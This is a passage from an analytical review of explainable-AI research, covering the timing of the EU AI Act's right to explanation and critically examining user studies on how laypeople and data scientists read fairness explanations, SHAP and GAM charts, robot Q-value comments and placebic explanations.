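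It is less clear when the right applies, and the AI Act's amended dates do not settle the question. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has nominally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense until December 2027. A customer could reply that the legislators postponed specific sections and did not include Article 86.

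The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The right may therefore never apply to a credit model that a private bank started using in 2026 and did not significantly change.

### An experiment on predicted reoffending

A right to an explanation is of limited use if people can't tell from the explanation whether something unfair happened. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues tested whether people can tell. They recruited 160 US workers in September 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 79% of the participants described themselves as white, and 62.5% were men.

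The participants judged a model that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Dodge and colleagues trained it on records from Broward County, Florida, related to COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial tool that helps judges estimate the risk of reoffending, and the news organisation ProPublica had reported that it often overestimated this risk for black defendants. Dodge and colleagues' model used a defendant's race, age, number of prior convictions, juvenile record and whether the charge was a felony. It was right about 67% of the time.

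The experiment contained two fairness problems. One affected the whole model. Half of the participants saw predictions from a model trained on the raw data, and the other half saw predictions from a model whose training data the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. Both models were logistic regressions, which add up contributions on the scale of log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + sum of (coefficient × feature value)

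Here p is the estimated probability of reoffending. The coefficient for being black was 0.177 in the raw model and −0.036 in the processed one. A coefficient of 0.177 multiplies the odds by about 1.19, so if the estimated probability for a white defendant is 50%, it is about 54% for an otherwise identical black defendant.

The other problem affected individual defendants. In 23 cases, changing only the defendant's race reversed the raw model's prediction. There were so few because race changes the estimate only slightly. Under the formula, a white defendant with a 30% predicted chance of reoffending would have a 34% chance if he were black, and the model would still predict that he won't reoffend. The raw model counts race against every black defendant, but this reverses the prediction only for people close to 50%.

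Each participant judged six defendants, two of whom came from these race-sensitive cases. For each one, they read the profile, made their own guess, and then saw the model's prediction with an explanation. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly, and wrote down why. Every participant saw only one of four styles of explanation:

| Style | What the explanation contained | Scope |
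|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs showing how strongly each feature category counts in the model | Whole model |
| Demographic | For each category, such as an age group, the share of past defendants with the predicted outcome | Whole model |
| Sensitivity | The changes to this defendant's profile that would reverse the prediction | One case |
| Case-based | The number of past defendants with an identical profile, and the share of them with the predicted outcome | One case |

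The sensitivity style is a counterfactual explanation. The demographic and case-based styles describe the data rather than the model's computation, since a logistic regression does not look up identical defendants to make a prediction.

On average, participants rated the processed model as fairer than the raw one, and the race-sensitive predictions as less fair than the others. The styles that explained one case widened the gap between race-sensitive and other predictions. This gap was significantly wider with the sensitivity style than with the influence style (p = 0.02), but the difference between the sensitivity and demographic styles was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Dodge and colleagues also expected the sensitivity style to stand out most for race-sensitive cases from the raw model, where it named race as the deciding factor, but their first analysis found no such effect (p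 = 0.66).

### How earlier positions changed the response

The expected effect, previously missing, was significant when the analysis included participants' views on using race to predict criminal risk (p = 0.03), and it depended on those views (p = 0.05). Participants had rated this practice, and the use of machine-learning software to replace or support human decisions, on scales such as unethical to ethical. About two thirds considered the use of race unfair, while 33.1% were neutral or considered it fair.

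Participants who objected to the use of race gave much lower fairness ratings when they read that a defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white. Those who were neutral or approved did not react negatively to such statements, and they rated the raw model no less fair than the processed one.

Participants' general position on machine learning had a stronger statistical effect than their position on race (F = 17.31 against 6.43). People who favoured machine learning gave higher fairness ratings overall, and explanations of the whole model raised their ratings further. This increase was clearest for the influence style (p = 0.01 compared with the case-based style). How much participants enjoyed thinking hard, measured by a short questionnaire, made no difference.

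The written comments show the criteria behind the ratings. Some people barely used the explanation. One trusted the software because they considered objective data better than subjective opinion, while another thought any such decision needed a human element. Others judged the algorithm separately from its inputs, like the participant who thought the algorithm was impartial but considered age and race unfair inputs. Several wanted facts the model didn't have, such as how long ago the last conviction was. One participant who saw the processed model worried that predictions might not reflect reality if race was not a predictor, so for this person, reducing the influence of race could make the model less fair.

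People applying these criteria reacted differently to each style of explanation. The influence style gave people the most detail about the process, which reassured some and gave others more to criticise. One participant approved because the model relied on age and prior convictions rather than race, and added their own theory that young people take more risks. The demographic style impressed people when the percentages were high, but it also led them to question the data. One suspected that the share of African Americans who did not reoffend was actually higher than the records showed.

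The case-based style tended to get the lowest ratings, although the differences from the two whole-model styles were marginal (p = 0.06 and 0.08). One participant thought it unfair that the software had compared a woman with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom barely more than half had reoffended. Another doubted that any two people are identical. The first complaint had some basis, since in 24% of the test data between 45% and 55% of the identical people had the predicted outcome, and in 16% fewer than half did. But these participants were partly judging the comparison with identical people, which the model had not used to make its predictions.

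### What a fairness rating measures

It would be easy to conclude that the sensitivity style informed the participants who objected to race and failed to inform the rest. The ratings can't show this, because a participant has to notice that race changed the prediction and also mind that it did. If noticing and minding are independent,

average drop in rating = share who notice × share who mind × drop among those who do both

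As an invented example, suppose that readers who understand an explanation and mind what it describes lower their rating by two points, and that two thirds of readers mind. An explanation that 90% of them understand then lowers the average rating by 0.9 × 2/3 × 2 = 1.2 points, while one that only 45% understand lowers it by 0.6. The first explanation would also lower it by 0.6 if only one third of its readers minded. A poorly understood explanation and a tolerant audience can therefore produce the same rating.

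The experiment gives good evidence that the explanations conveyed some information. All four styles covered the same pool of defendants, so the defendants can't explain why the gap between race-sensitive and other cases was wider with one style than with another. The overall gap is weaker evidence. The model's confidence was very low for the race-sensitive defendants, so participants may often have guessed the opposite outcome and called the prediction unfair because they disagreed with it. This would be belief bias, and the analysis did not account for whether a participant's guess matched the model's prediction.

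The higher ratings from people who already favoured machine learning are weaker evidence that they learned something from the explanations. The influence style describes the model accurately, and they may have found that description reassuring. But the demographic style also tended to raise their ratings (p = 0.10), and it doesn't show how the model weighs the features. If that weak result is real, it looks more like the explanations confirmed a view they already held.

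Users can also rate an explanation favourably because it leaves out the problem. One participant, who saw the raw model with the sensitivity style, wrote, "The rationale is so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair". The raw model used race in every prediction, but this style mentions race only when changing it would reverse the result. It exposed the bias better than the other styles in race-sensitive cases, but hid it in all other cases. Bhatt and colleagues also warn of deliberate concealment, citing research in which developers could manipulate feature attributions to hide a model's unfairness.

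The evidence on prior positions has two weaknesses. Dodge and colleagues measured these positions after the six cases. Someone who had just read that race reversed a prediction may have condemned the use of race more strongly than they would have beforehand, so the "prior" position may partly be a result of the explanation. The groups were also too small to show that people who are neutral or favourable towards using race don't react to the sensitivity style at all. The 160 participants were split into eight groups of about 20, and on average only seven people in each group held those views.

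A stronger experiment would record people's positions beforehand and, alongside the fairness rating, ask whether the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been white. Someone who answers correctly and still rates the prediction as fair has understood the explanation and disagrees about race, while someone who answers wrongly has missed the information, whatever their rating. Dodge and colleagues' only factual check asked which feature in a list the software did not use. Everyone passed, but a person can know that race is an input without knowing that it decided a case. A defendant who wants to contest a prediction needs to know that race decided it, even if a third of the public wouldn't find that unfair.

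## Data scientists reading two explanation tools

Dodge and colleagues recruited their participants from a general marketplace for online tasks. Data scientists should read explanations better than those participants, since they build models for a living and often choose the tools that explain them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They trained models on data with known faults, gave data scientists one of two popular explanation tools, and checked whether they noticed the faults. The tools were the SHAP software package and InterpretML, which fits a GAM and plots its curves.

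To choose realistic faults, the researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about problems in their daily work. Five of the problems concerned the data: missing values, changes over time, duplicates under different names, redundant features and arbitrary categories. The sixth was that it is hard to improve a model after looking at only a few of its errors. Six interviews can't produce a complete list, but they tied the later tests to problems that practitioners have.

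### Faults in the income data

The data came from 1994 US census records, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The most instructive fault concerns age. When a person's age is missing, an analyst may fill the gap with the average, which was 38 in these records. This does limited harm if the gaps are scattered at random, but Kaur and colleagues put them all among the high earners by changing the age to 38 for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000.

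Suppose 250 people in the records really are 38, 80 of them (32%) are high earners, and the replacement adds another 240 high earners. The records now list 490 people aged 38, of whom 320 (65%) earn more than $50,000, while the share at 37 and 39 stays at about 30%. A model trained on these records learns to predict a much higher chance of a high income for every 38-year-old, and its chart for age has a spike at 38. The chart is faithful to the model, so to find the mistake, a reader has to think about the world and notice that people's chances of a high income don't double at 38 and fall back a year later.

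Eleven data scientists from a large technology company took part in the observed sessions. Six were randomly assigned to use the GAM tool and five to use SHAP. Each received a printed tutorial and a notebook (a document that combines code and its results) with the data, the trained model and the charts. They explored these freely, then answered ten questions, six of them about the problems from the interviews.

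| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced age with 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employees under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, which divides its importance between two features | 3 |
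| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Too few examples for debugging | Asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, even with generous scoring that counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more testing, as finding one. The average also overstates how much the charts helped, because people can doubt that a model from 1994 still works without seeing a chart, and the question raised that issue directly. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to find the four faults in the data itself, and they did so 11 times, or 25%.

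They were nevertheless confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Their average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 wrong predictions, where most of them saw that the task couldn't be done properly.

### Real charts and nonsensical ones

Kaur and colleagues then ran a survey with the same data, models and tools. They kept 197 of 253 responses after removing those with gibberish or repeated text. They again assigned each participant to one tool at random, but this time they showed about half of the participants nonsensical explanations. They made these by rearranging the feature names in the charts of overall importance and of individual predictions, so that the least important features appeared to matter most.

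Participants answered questions about the model's most important features, the relationship between age and income, one correct prediction and one wrong one. In a typical multiple-choice question, they had to pick the third most important feature according to the explanation. They also rated their confidence and said how ready they thought the model was for deployment. The survey took about 44 minutes on average. Unlike the 11 people in the sessions, survey participants could not run their own analyses.

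People who used the GAM tool read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, felt more confident that they understood them, and found the work less demanding. The researchers concluded that GAM explanations are easier to understand. However, the two tools explained different models. Computing SHAP explanations for the GAM would have taken too long, so the SHAP group saw explanations of a model that combines many decision trees. Both models were right about 90% of the time, but they may have used the features differently, and the charts also had different layouts. The study fairly compares the two packages as a user would encounter them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method. The researchers also had a stake in the GAM tool, InterpretML. Five of the six worked at Microsoft Research, whose page for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) presents InterpretML together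 with an algorithm developed there. However, they registered their main comparisons before analysing the data, which limited their ability to pick favourable results.

Participants who saw the nonsensical charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they used the GAM tool. Kaur and colleagues found this reassuring, because it means that the mere presence of a chart does not convince everyone. But participants' confidence in the explanations did not fall, although the explanations were the only thing the researchers had changed. On average, people blamed the model for a fault in the chart, seemingly because they assumed that whatever the chart showed was true of the model. NLP practitioners name faithfulness as a main requirement, yet these participants rated a plainly unfaithful explanation just as reasonable as the real one.

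Lower confidence in the model didn't make people more cautious about using it either. About two thirds of all participants considered it ready for deployment, while 18.3% gave it a low rating and 14.2% were neutral. The ratings did not differ significantly between real and nonsensical charts. Participants faced no consequences for a favourable rating, though, and someone who has to answer for the model's mistakes may be stricter.

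The survey also asked what the axes of each chart represented. One axis always showed the contribution scores, under the label "Score" or "Shap value". Three researchers graded the descriptions:

| Description of the score axis | Charts of one prediction | Charts of one feature | Charts of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
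| Only repeated the label | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People who misunderstood the scores often thought they were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. Someone who makes this mistake with the age chart would read the spike as a finding about the income of 38-year-olds.

The percentages probably make data scientists look worse than they are. A person can use a score sensibly without being able to define it, and the researchers admit they found it hard to separate a general understanding of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores. Some participants may also have had little real experience, since the researchers recruited partly through social media, offered a $20 gift card, and relied on people's own ratings of their experience. For *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues advertised a similar study on Reddit and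 LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI literacy. In interviews, most of these people turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI to get through the study. The team discarded that round and recruited again through more trusted channels. Participants in the 2020 study didn't have generative AI to help them, but their experience was no easier to verify.

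### A well-known tool and a good story

Comments from both studies show that some participants saw a fault and accepted it. One user of the GAM tool noticed that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and didn't know why, but decided that it made sense because the explanation showed it so clearly. A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the ages and, when the result matched the chart, reported the highest possible confidence. But the test used the same false ages as the model, so its result was bound to match.

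Both tools are public and widely used, and several participants trusted them for that reason without fully understanding them. One admitted not understanding what SHAP values were, but assumed they must be included in such a popular tool for a reason. A tool's popularity is some evidence that it computes the scores correctly, but not that the ages in the data were filled in correctly.

Others made up stories to make sense of strange charts. One survey participant approved of the model's higher scores for widowed people because, the participant reasoned, they are more likely to inherit assets. Another, who saw nonsensical SHAP charts, combined a college education, full-time work in the private sector, marriage and being white into the profile of a high earner, and said it "makes actual sense". The profile may accurately describe who earned well in the United States in 1994, but the participant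 already knew all this, so a false chart could prompt the story as easily as a true one. This is belief bias, and these participants planned to use such stories to convince customers. Others would have asked the customer to trust their judgment, which they based on experience with similar performance figures rather than on the explanations.

Expecting more from an explanation had the opposite effect. Kaur and colleagues report that two people in the observed sessions used their tool too little. One objected that the GAM tool offered a visualisation without an interpretation, so it wasn't an explanation. The other lost faith in SHAP because they couldn't understand how it calculated the scores, and wanted to go back and check every answer. This participant's high expectations made them less willing to use the charts but better at critiquing them. They noticed that the scales differed from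 chart to chart, which many others missed, and those others misjudged how much each feature contributed as a result.

A minority of survey participants used the charts as the designers had intended. One asked what was going on with people aged 37 and 38. Another wondered whether a bank should approve loans for married people and not for single ones, given that marital status was the strongest predictor. These participants tended to argue against deployment.

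### Why a plausible story is enough

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) explains such behaviour with Weick's theory of "sensemaking" from organisational research, which describes how people fit new or surprising information into a framework they already have. In his view, people want an understanding that is good enough to get on with what they were doing. Once they find a coherent story that agrees with their experience, they have little reason to keep looking for the accurate one.

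Plausibility over accuracy is one of seven properties of sensemaking that Kaur, Adar and colleagues apply to model explanations. Some of the others also fit the comments from 2020. People build a story around a few cues, as with the spike at 38. They take their social surroundings into account, including what others use and who will judge their conclusions. They prefer explanations that support a positive view of themselves. They also make sense of things by looking back on them, and showing an explanation together with the prediction may prevent this. The remaining properties concern the order in which people see information and the emotions that interruptions cause.

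The paper illustrates the danger with software that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The software's explanations highlight parts of the lungs, but also areas near the edge of the image that depend on how the X-ray was taken. These areas predict the diagnosis in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. A radiologist who notices them could assume that the patient coughed and moved, and carry on. Kaur, Adar and colleagues argue that the radiologist would be less likely to miss the anomaly if they first had to think about what a proper explanation would highlight. They also want tools to encourage users to question the model, for instance by showing the least important features, pointing out uncertain predictions or prompting users to check whether a score makes sense. They took these ideas from organisations such as air traffic control, which avoid disasters by treating every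 small failure as a warning.

The theory fits the comments well, but this is weak support, since the paper cites the 2020 study as part of its evidence and uses constructed examples for the rest. A theory with seven properties can also fit almost any reaction after the fact. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) properly tested a related idea, bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an option that is good enough. In one example from their paper, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic, and the reader has to choose a change that would reverse the prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 sounds right, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it wouldn't reverse the prediction for someone in first class, whereas lowering the fare from $52.55 to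 $10 would.

In the experiment, 119 practitioners answered questions of this kind. A control group worked without explanation tools, two groups had GAM or SHAP charts, and two had interactive tools that let them explore the model. People with the static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Some of the time saved may be harmless, because people without charts have to explore the data themselves. The 2020 study had no group without a tool, so it could show only that the charts failed to reveal the faults. This experiment suggests that charts can make understanding worse by replacing investigation. The researchers had expected the interactive tools to encourage careful thought, but these also led to inaccurate answers and took more effort. People who felt less confident and more sceptical were more likely to answer accurately.

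### Reading what the chart leaves out

Many of the participants' errors involved information that the charts did not contain. When asked how they would use the tools at work, some survey participants in 2020 listed automatic checks for social bias, which neither tool can perform. Xuan, Small and colleagues measured this kind of over-interpretation directly in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024). Their 200 participants were mostly laypeople from the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms.

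The participants saw explanations of models that estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). There were four kinds: a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a plot of how the prediction changes with two of the features, a counterfactual, and the model itself as an equation or a decision tree. For each, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on BMI and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. A participant who agreed that higher values would raise it was drawing on general knowledge.

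| Explanation | Correct about what it stated |
|---|---|
| Plot of two features | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Equation or decision tree | 50% |

When the information was missing, participants did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three options. Results for the other three kinds of explanation were significantly lower. With the bar chart, participants who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

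Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also more misleading. Their data only partly support this. The bar chart and the plot did worse than counterfactuals on missing information, but not significantly worse than the equation or the tree, which people understood least. There is much stronger evidence that people read too much into every kind of explanation.

The result is less certain to apply to data scientists. Participants with a background in science or technology averaged 2.74 correct answers out of four on what the explanations stated, against 2.46 for the rest, but they were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. Only 61 people had such a background, and so few participants knew much about machine learning that hardly any of the 61 can have been specialists in it.

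Specialists can misread explanations in subtler ways. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor whose 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor may assume that similar patients have similar values. If the value for a 53-year-old is zero, she may conclude that her own patient's prediction would rise by 0.22 in ten years. And if the values in a plot increase with age, she may think that the prediction always does too. None of these conclusions is safe when features interact. People who read SHAP plots as if they were GAM curves will therefore sometimes be wrong. This may be another reason to prefer GAMs, although the survey's multiple-choice questions tested simpler readings.

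### What experience changes

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more often in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. They were also less confident in the explanations and the models, and less willing to deploy the models. Experience accounts for only about 3% of the variation in confidence in the explanations (a correlation of −0.17) and 7% for the models (−0.27), though Kaur and colleagues call these links strong. The study's preregistration did not include these analyses.

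Some participants did not fit the pattern. One with two months of experience worried that the peak between 35 and 39 described one group of people who would soon grow older. Another, with four years of experience, found nothing suspicious in nonsensical charts. Kaur and colleagues think that an accurate mental model of the tool is the decisive factor. Without one, experience may just make people trust their intuition more. The 2024 experiment casts doubt on this view too, because neither experience nor a more accurate mental model kept people from settling for plausible but wrong answers.

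It may also be hard to become fully expert in explanation methods. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports a study of 18 practitioners at a large technology company who worked with text. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with explanation methods, such as defining the problem to investigate and coping with practices that differed between teams. Seven practitioners then tried early designs for a tool to help them. The researchers concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular training within their work, however experienced they were. Seven people at one company are a small basis for such a general label, but it fits the NLP specialists who valued faithfulness but had no agreed way to test for it.

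The most recent evidence comes from the second round of Naqvi and colleagues' study, which involved 12 experts and 11 novices, all aged 21 to 30. The researchers observed them as they explored the Titanic data with SHAP charts and a tutorial, then had them answer ten multiple-choice questions about the model. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. The gap is less than one question, and with so few people it could easily be chance. The researchers attribute it to different ways of working. Novices studied all the charts and let them guide the analysis, which made them open to new ideas but more likely to rely on SHAP too much. Experts began with their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively, which made them more critical but less flexible.

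Both groups did fairly well, which shows that data scientists can read SHAP charts when they have a tutorial and time to explore. But the questions did not require anyone to find a planted fault, so we don't know whether the same people would have questioned a spike at 38. The overconfidence seen in 2020 also persisted. Experts got about a quarter of the questions wrong and still rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7.

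## One robot task seen by people with and without AI training

Data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study often trusted SHAP scores that they couldn't define, but the study had no untrained group to compare them with. For *The Who in XAI* (2021; final version 2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed the same explanations to people with and without AI training.

One group was 96 undergraduates at a US university who were taking an AI course and had already taken exams on the type of learning the robots used. The other was 83 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The study used a knowledge test, self-ratings and a question about past AI classes to separate the groups. All participants were adults aged 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

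Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos of three robots succeeding and failing. The same program controlled all three robots, so they made the same moves and differed only in the comments beside them. In one scene, the robot that gave reasons had a comment about waiting patiently for a gap between the boulders. The robot that stated its actions had the comment "I will stand still", and the robot that gave numbers had a list of five. Participants knew the robots only as Robots A, B and C, and were not told how the comments were produced.

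### What the five numbers contain

The program had learned by Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and receives rewards or penalties. For every situation and every possible action, it stores a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action. After each attempt it moves the old estimate some way towards a target:

target = reward now + discount × highest Q-value in the next situation

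The discount makes later rewards count for less. In an invented example, the program loses 1 point for taking a step, the best option in the next situation is worth 4 and the discount is 0.9, so the target is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. If the old estimate was 2.0 and the program moves it a tenth of the way toward the target, the new Q-value is 2.06. After training, the program picks the action with the highest Q-value.

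These are the numbers from the scene with the boulders, rounded to two decimals:

| Option | Q-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | −2.13 |
| 2 | −8.98 |
| 3 | −9.98 |
| 4 | 2.07 |

The paper's description of the picture omits the decimal point for option 2, so −8.98 is only the likely reading.

Someone who knows the rule can tell that the robot will choose option 4, that option 0 is a fairly close second, and that options 2 and 3 look much worse. But the list doesn't show which movement each option stands for. Option 4 is presumably standing still, because all three robots make the same move in this scene and the actions robot names that move in its comment. A viewer who saw only the numbers could not work this out.

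The numbers also don't show why one option is better than another, because a Q-value is a total that doesn't record its parts. The −9.98 might reflect a boulder one step away or lava further on. In the invented example, a reward of 2.6 now with nothing afterwards gives the same target as a penalty of 1 now followed by a situation worth 4.

The numbers have gaps, but they are the only comments of the three kinds that come directly from the decision procedure. A separate neural translation network generated the reasons, producing what a person might have said while making the same moves. Ehsan and colleagues describe these reasons as plausible, but nothing in the Q-values corresponds to patience or a plan to wait. The experiment therefore compared plausible reasons of doubtful faithfulness, bare statements of the action, and faithful numbers that were nearly unreadable.

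### How the two groups ranked the robots

Participants ranked the three robots on five questions, without ties, and explained each ranking in writing. The questions were how understandable the robot's explanations were, how confident the participant was in its ability, how intelligent it seemed, how friendly it seemed, and how willing the participant was to give it a second chance after it failed.

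| Question | Students on the AI course | Workers without AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons first, actions second, numbers last | Numbers last; no clear difference between reasons and actions (p = 0.187) |
| Confidence | Reasons first; no clear difference between actions and numbers (p = 0.869) | Numbers last; no clear difference between reasons and actions (p = 0.362) |
| Intelligence | Reasons first, numbers second, actions last | No clear differences |
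| Friendliness | Reasons first, actions second, numbers last | Reasons first, actions second, numbers last |
| Second chance | Reasons first; no clear difference between actions and numbers (p = 0.902) | Numbers last; no clear difference between reasons and actions (p = 0.083) |

The students preferred the robot that gave reasons on every question. The workers showed a clear preference for it only on friendliness, and on the other four questions the robot that made plain statements did about as well. The workers may not have considered the two robots equal, though, especially on the question about a second chance, where a larger sample might have shown a preference.

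The students considered the numbers robot more intelligent than the actions robot (p = 0.011), even though they found the actions robot easier to understand (p = 0.002). Intelligence was the only question on which either group rated the numbers robot above the actions robot.

The direct comparison between the groups only weakly supports the conclusion that training makes people see intelligence in numbers. The students did not rank the numbers robot significantly higher for intelligence than the workers did (p = 0.178), but they did rank the actions robot significantly lower (p = 0.031). Training may have made them less impressed by bare statements rather than more impressed by numbers. With three places and no ties, moving one robot down moves another up, so it is impossible to tell from the rankings which of these happened.

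The groups differed more clearly on confidence, second chance and understandability, where students ranked the numbers robot higher than the workers did. For understandability, the students' odds of giving it a higher rank were almost nine times the workers' (1 / 0.114 = 8.8), although the students still ranked it last.

### What each group saw in the numbers

The written answers suggest that both groups overrated the numbers, but for different reasons. Many students took them as a sign of an algorithm. One did not understand how the robot with the numbers worked but could see that it was using calculations, and saw no sign that the actions robot was making decisions. Both robots ran on the same algorithm. Few students worked out that the numbers stood for actions and that the robot chose the highest, and even fewer recognised them as a measure of reward, although all the students had studied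 such methods.

Several students also valued the numbers because they expected to be able to debug the robot or predict its behaviour once they knew what the numbers meant. One wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things", and considered numbers concrete and objective, unlike language. Model builders expressed the same prior idea in interviews, that a good explanation helps to find out what went wrong. The students applied this idea even though they could not yet interpret the numbers.

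Some of the workers were impressed by output they could not understand. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity. The numbers robot came last on four of the workers' five questions. These views may explain why it did not come last on the fifth, intelligence, though it did not come first either.

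The workers mainly wanted confirmation from a comment. They liked that the actions robot did what its comment announced, and one took this to mean that "nothing crazy is going on". Some took its short, factual statements as a sign of confidence. Ehsan and colleagues had included these statements as a neutral baseline and had not expected anyone to find them explanatory. But comparing an announced move with the actual one is a sensible check for someone who depends on a robot and can't repair it.

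Ehsan and colleagues call the students' faith in numbers unwarranted, which seems too harsh. A student who thinks Q-values would be useful for debugging is partly right. If the values were labeled, they would show which move the robot almost made, information that neither of the other robots' comments contains. The researchers grant that the numbers have some explanatory power. The students' mistake was to conclude that the robot that gave numbers was more intelligent or more reliable, when participants had seen all three robots make identical moves.

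The two groups apparently agreed about what was humanlike, since Ehsan and colleagues report no difference between them here and quote members of both about the robot that gave reasons. Students and workers felt that it shared its thinking, as if they were talking with it. One student called it the most humanlike in its explanations, and a worker compared it to a friend who analyses a problem with you. Its jokes also made it seem humanlike. Participants credited it with emotional intelligence, and some wanted it to succeed because they liked it. Willingness to give this robot a second chance may therefore be a poor measure of how well people thought it could cross the lava.

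### Students instead of developers, rankings instead of decisions

The robot that gave reasons also made longer, more varied and funnier comments than "I will stand still". The experiment can't separate the effect of these qualities from the effect of the reasons, so it doesn't show that people preferred the robot because it explained itself. A fourth robot that chatted just as amusingly without giving reasons would have helped.

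The comparison can't isolate the effect of an AI background because Ehsan and colleagues couldn't assign it at random. Students at one university differ from paid online workers in other ways too, and the researchers mention familiarity with technology as one possible difference. They also use the students as stand-ins for future developers, which is reasonable for studying how habits of mind form but less so for predicting what professionals do. Working developers would normally have the labels, and they may also trust numbers less than third-year students do, since people with more experience were slightly less confident in explanations in the 2020 survey of data scientists.

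The written answers are rich, but the paper mostly uses words such as "many" and "some" to describe how common each view was, so we don't know how many of the 83 workers equated obscurity with intelligence.

The biggest limitation is that participants didn't have to use the explanations for any task, such as predicting the robot's next move, looking for a fault or deciding which robot to send. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the students who expected to be able to debug the robot could do so. A forward prediction test would have been easy to add by pausing the video and asking what the robot would do next. Most people would presumably fail it with unlabelled numbers, but the students might do better with labelled numbers than with the reasons they preferred.

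### Explanations without content

The actions robot's comments give no reason for its moves, so they come close to placebic, or uninformative, explanations. The idea comes from psychology, where Langer and others showed in 1978 that people accept an uninformative excuse as long as the inconvenience is small. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews studies that applied this idea to AI. In 2019, Eiband and others found that users trusted a system that recommended healthy choices more when it gave a real explanation, and that a placebic explanation had the same effect.

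Later results in the review are mixed. In one study, placebic explanations made people agree with an AI classifier more often than no explanation did. In another, they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. The 2019 finding therefore doesn't show that any text will persuade people.

Shymanski and colleagues then tested whether people who are satisfied with an explanation have learned anything from it. They gave 189 people in the United States invented cases about Social Security, the state pension, and asked them to choose the age at which a person or couple should start claiming to get the highest total payout. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best answer, and two of the three groups also received an explanation from an "AI agent". Participants then completed ten test cases without explanations and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

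For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", which only restates that filing at 70 is best. The actionable explanation was that the person will live long, so claiming later pays off through higher monthly payments. A reader can apply that reasoning to the next case.

| Group (63 people each) | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
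|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People who had read actionable explanations made smaller errors in the test than those who had read placebic ones (p = 0.0025). They also earned significantly larger bonuses than people without explanations (p = 0.036), but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073). Reading placebic explanations did not improve people's results.

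Yet the two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the agent. The researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, here half a point on a seven-point scale. An ordinary test that finds no difference can't show equality, because the sample may have been too small to detect one. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

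It also covers only one of the three ratings. The researchers could not show that people given the two kinds of explanation were equally satisfied with the practice section, or that they found the explanations equally helpful. The researchers had expected people given placebic explanations to be more satisfied with the practice than people given none, but they were not. Unlike the 2019 study, this experiment provides no evidence that people respond better to an empty explanation than to none.

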